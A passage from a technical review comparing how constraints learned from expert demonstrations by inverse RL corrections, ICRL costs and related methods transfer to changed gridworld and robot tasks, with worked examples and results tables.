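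The old correction fails because its penalties are too small when the goal is worth more. On the paper's maps, the learned corrections run from roughly −0.4 to 0.2. Suppose, ignoring random moves, that the goal is three moves away through a forbidden cell and four by the permitted route. If the goal is worth 1, the forbidden route gains 0.7³ − 0.7⁴, or about 0.10, so a penalty of 0.4 is more than enough to deter the agent. If the goal is worth 15, the gain rises to about 1.54, roughly four times the penalty.

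Apart from the extra random moves, each target task is its source task in different units. If the goal is worth 15 times as much, multiplying the correction by 15 restores the source behaviour exactly. A solver that adjusts a multiplier would search for a large enough factor automatically, but the user would first have to remove the positive corrections because they would become negative costs.

The learned costs were also much larger than the corrections, with colour scales whose maximums range from about 2.5 on one map to 15 on another. The paper's settings cap the parameter Nu at 1. If Nu is the multiplier, as the penalty settings listed next to it suggest, the safe agents also faced a penalty of limited size, and part of their advantage may come from the larger learned costs.

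A further test on the first map changes only the reward. The constraint is soft, with a limit of 0.015, and the goal's value rises from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The transferred cost is safe at every value, but the transferred correction is safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 onwards. By the same argument about units, raising the goal's value to 1.4 is equivalent to shrinking the correction to 71% of its learned size, and raising it to 1.6 to shrinking it to 63%. So the learned correction was about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as it needed to be, and it protected only against increases within that margin.

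### A robot with noisier sensors

Yue and colleagues' only continuous test uses the benchmark's Half-Cheetah task. In the target task, they multiply rewards by 1.1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every observation. They again use three seeds and report only training curves. In the source task, IRC reaches a violation rate of zero with a good feasible reward sooner than ICRL. In the target task, IRC's correction no longer prevents violations, and ICRL's cost function does better.

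The change in reward is surprisingly small for such a result. A factor of 1.1 is equivalent to making the correction 9% smaller, and on the grid the correction still worked at a factor of 1.4. Noise may matter more, because it makes the robot harder to control and gives the learned function inputs unlike those it was trained on. Yue and colleagues don't test the two changes separately, so it is hard to say whether this failure has much to do with their theorem about rewards.

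The version of IRL also matters. The listed settings specify IRL-Base, the simplest of Hugessen and colleagues' methods, rather than the stronger IRL-Plus. Yue and colleagues built the comparison on Hugessen and colleagues' codebase and the ICRL benchmark's codebase. If each method kept its usual policy optimiser, IRC used soft actor-critic and ICRL used PPO, as in the comparison on the training task.

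### Moving a constraint to another robot

Anwar and colleagues had tested transfer four years earlier, with larger changes. They applied the Ant's constraint, which keeps it at −3 or above, to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a point-like robot. The point robot earns reward for circling the origin counter-clockwise at a distance of 10, so the boundary cuts off part of its circle. Because the point robot has no legs, the team first relearned the constraint using only the Ant's two horizontal position coordinates, which both robots share.

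Anwar and colleagues did the same with the two baselines from their training tasks, GACL and the simple classifier. For every method, they used PPO to solve the same constrained problem in the target tasks, with a new multiplier and with 1 − ζ as the cost, where ζ is that method's classifier.

This test is much closer to what Hugessen and colleagues propose, and the result counts against their proposal. Over five seeds, only the agents using MECL's constraint reached the expert's level on the new robots. Agents using either baseline's classifier never broke the constraint, but they earned less than an agent that ignored it. That agent's reward is a very low standard, because the test environment ends an episode at the first violation, which leaves little time to collect reward. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines forbid too many state-action pairs.

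GACL's result has a likely explanation that the paper doesn't discuss. When an adversarial classifier can no longer tell the learner from the expert, its output ζ is about 0.5 for everything they both do. Adding log ζ to the reward then only adds a constant, which does no harm in a task of fixed length. But if 1 − ζ is used as a cost, it adds 0.5 per step, or 75 over the point robot's 150 steps before discounting. The limit is close to zero, so the multiplier keeps rising until the known reward hardly matters.

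Setting the limit from the expert's average cost would have removed this constant. MECL avoids the problem through its regulariser, which keeps the cost near zero unless fitting the data requires other values. Hugessen and colleagues' L2 penalty has a similar effect on expert data, so their learned function might transfer better than GACL's. The experiment shows that re-solving is not enough if the learned function has an arbitrary offset that the limit doesn't account for.

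GACL's classifier may also have marked large areas as unusual because the Ant expert never went there. The expert had no reason to follow a circle, so a function that measures resemblance to its behaviour would tend to penalise most of the point robot's route. MECL's regulariser helps with this too, because it biases the learned constraint towards permitting whatever the data do not rule out.

### Costs taken from an IRL reward

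Jang and colleagues report a better outcome for the same general idea. To split the learned reward into a task reward and a residual cost, they choose the task reward whose policy π_p is closest to the overall reward's policy π, which means minimising

the average over states of D_KL(π_p ‖ π).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. In practice, they estimate each action's long-run value under both rewards and assume that each policy chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of those values.

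They tested the method on three simulated tasks: carrying an object on a tray, following a wall at a set distance, and wiping. For the tray task, they collected 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested in 6,000 new environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. Across the tasks, the method's success rate in new scenarios was up to 72% higher than that of the next best of five baselines, which included IRL and constraint-learning methods. A real robot arm also carried trays and followed walls using the learned constraints.

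This is the strongest evidence that a function learned by IRL can work as a constraint in a new task. However, the "up to" figure comes from the most favourable comparison. The method also assumes different information from ICRL, because the user supplies features that the task reward may depend on, but not the reward itself. The comparison therefore tests the whole approach, and the method's success could come from the split as much as from IRL.

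Whether the residual is task-agnostic, as Liu and colleagues describe it, depends on the features. Suppose IRL learns an overall reward of 4 for the shortcut, 7 for the detour and 5 for a permitted long road, and the user allows only non-negative multiples of the known rewards (10, 7 and 5 respectively) as the task reward. Every positive multiple favours the shortcut and moves the policy away from the expert's. The task reward whose policy is closest to the expert's is therefore zero, and the whole overall reward becomes the constraint.

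If the demonstrations contain only the detour, Jang and colleagues' rule sets the limit at the detour's cost of −7. The long road's cost of −5 exceeds that limit, so the agent may never take it, although nothing is wrong with it. The tray task avoids this conflict because the expert carries the tray to the goal, and a reward for getting there explains much of the expert's behaviour.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* reports a less favourable result for IRL. Lindner and colleagues tested their method in gridworlds and a driving simulation with several constraints, and found that the learned constraints transferred safely to different tasks and environments. The IRL-based alternatives often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies. The learner does not know the demonstrators' rewards, which may differ between demonstrations. The IRL methods therefore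 had a harder problem than IRC, which starts from the known reward.

### Uses that need a boundary

Some controllers have no reward to which a user could add a penalty. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* starts from a reference controller that steers towards a goal without regard for safety, and adds a filter that changes its commands as little as possible. The filter relies on a control barrier function B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment the filter picks the command closest to the reference controller's that satisfies

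dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe region B may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross.

Training B requires states labelled safe or unsafe. To get these labels, the method learns a constraint function that outputs values near 1 on the learner's states and near −1 on the expert's, then labels a state unsafe if its output is above a threshold. After that, only the boundary between safe and unsafe states matters, so a penalty that is correct on average but imprecise near the boundary would produce wrong labels where the filter needs correct ones.

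In simulations with the filter, a simple point robot collided in 0% of runs, an inverted pendulum in 0.2%, a car in 1.8% and a quadrotor in 17.1%. With a filter trained on the true labels, the rates were 0%, 0.6%, 0.3% and 1.5%, respectively. A slower version of the training reduced the quadrotor's collision rate from 17.1% to 9.3%, while two other methods of learning barriers from demonstrations had rates of 66% and 75% on the same task. The threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across tasks, and a poor choice can make the results much worse.

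The paper does not compare the learned constraint with one from IRL, although a user could in principle apply a threshold to an IRL cost and train the same filter. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) makes a similar comparison for planning. It uses SMODICE, which imitates an expert by matching the distribution of visited states, and converts the method's score for each state into a map of permitted and forbidden states. It then compares this map with one from ICSDICE, which learns a constraint from a fixed dataset. Both methods receive the same expert data and the same additional data, which may contain violations.

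In four mazes, the same planner finds a route within the area each map permits, and the same controller follows it. In five robot tasks, both maps filter the data for the same policy-learning procedure. The table gives the number of steps per 1,000 that violate the true constraint. CF-KKT is the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Task | SMODICE (imitation) | ICSDICE (constraint learning) | CF-KKT |
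|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: Obstacle | 175 | 174 | 42 |
| Maze: Wide | 226 | 200 | 85 |
| Maze: Disk | 181 | 140 | 80 |
| Maze: Zigzag | 230 | 209 | 93 |
| Ant, speed limit | 87 | 88 | 3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 124 | 82 | 15 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 83 | 111 | 18 |
| Half-Cheetah, position | 313 | 83 | 54 |
| Walker, speed limit | 38 | 170 | 74 |

ICSDICE has a small advantage in the mazes, where both methods reach the goal from about 17 to 19 of 20 starting points. The robot results are mixed and vary so much between the ten seeds that most of the differences mean little. SMODICE's best result, on Walker, comes with a much lower reward. When both methods supply only a set of forbidden states, ICSDICE, the dedicated constraint learner, is no longer clearly better than SMODICE, the converted imitation method.

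SMODICE is an imperfect stand-in for a reward correction, though, because it scores states by how well they match the expert's, not by what the known reward fails to explain. The tasks also stay the same between learning and planning, so the comparison tests the conversion into a forbidden set but not whether that set transfers to a new task.

CF-KKT does much better than ICSDICE on every task, although its constraint learner is trained only on safe demonstrations. It uses them to train a model of the dynamics, then perturbs short stretches of the expert's actions and predicts the outcomes. If a perturbed sequence would have earned more than the expert's, CF-KKT treats this as evidence that the sequence violates a constraint. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. ICRL makes the same inference from high-reward actions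 that the expert didn't take, but CF-KKT doesn't need an agent to carry the actions out. CF-KKT combines this evidence with a second training term, based on the conditions that an optimal constrained trajectory must satisfy.

The inference also depends heavily on the known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, violations for the Ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match both the reward's values and its slope reduced violations to 67. A user who wants to reuse a constraint therefore needs an accurate reward when learning it, regardless of how the multiplier is handled.

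In an additional test on Half-Cheetah, Zhang and colleagues used only the part of their method based on the optimality conditions. It had fewer violations and a higher feasible reward than MECL, and did about as well as GACL. This is more evidence from an unchanged task that a method with a penalised reward can match or beat the standard constraint learner.

### The missing comparison

| Experiment | What changed | Function carried over | Method of reuse | Result |
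|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, four grids | Goal worth 2 to 15 times as much; twice the random moves | IRC correction | Added unchanged to the new reward | Violations |
| The same grids | The same | ICRL cost | Constraint in the new task | No violations; reward near the expert's |
| Yue and colleagues, soft constraint | Goal worth up to twice as much | IRC correction and ICRL cost | As on the four grids | Correction unsafe from 1.6 times; cost safe throughout |
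| Yue and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | Rewards 10% higher; noisy observations | IRC correction and ICRL cost | As on the four grids | Correction unsafe; cost does better |
| Anwar and colleagues | Robot's body, and in one case its reward | MECL constraint | Constraint with a new multiplier | Expert-level reward |
| The same robots | The same | GACL classifier | Constraint with a new multiplier | No violations, but very low reward |
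| Jang and colleagues | Objects, starts and goals | Residual of an IRL reward | Constraint with a new multiplier | Success rate up to 72% above the next best method |
| Lindner and colleagues | Tasks and environments | Set of safe policies | New reward maximised within the set | Safe; IRL alternatives often unsafe |
| *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions* | Nothing | ICRL constraint | Threshold, then a safety filter | Collisions in 0% to 17% of runs |
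| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Imitation score and ICRL constraint | Forbidden set with the same planner | Constraint slightly better in mazes; mixed on robots |

None of these experiments takes a cost learned by Hugessen and colleagues' method, re-solves it as a constraint in a changed task, and compares it with an ICRL cost under the same policy optimiser. Anwar and colleagues come closest, since they change the task and use one constrained solver for every method, but GACL's classifier has the offset problem and their limit doesn't correct it. Jang and colleagues re-solve a cost that comes from IRL, but without a known reward. Yue and colleagues use the right two methods and change the task in the right way. Each of their experiments would need only one more run, in which the correction, restricted to penalties, becomes the cost in the constrained problem they already solve for ICRL.
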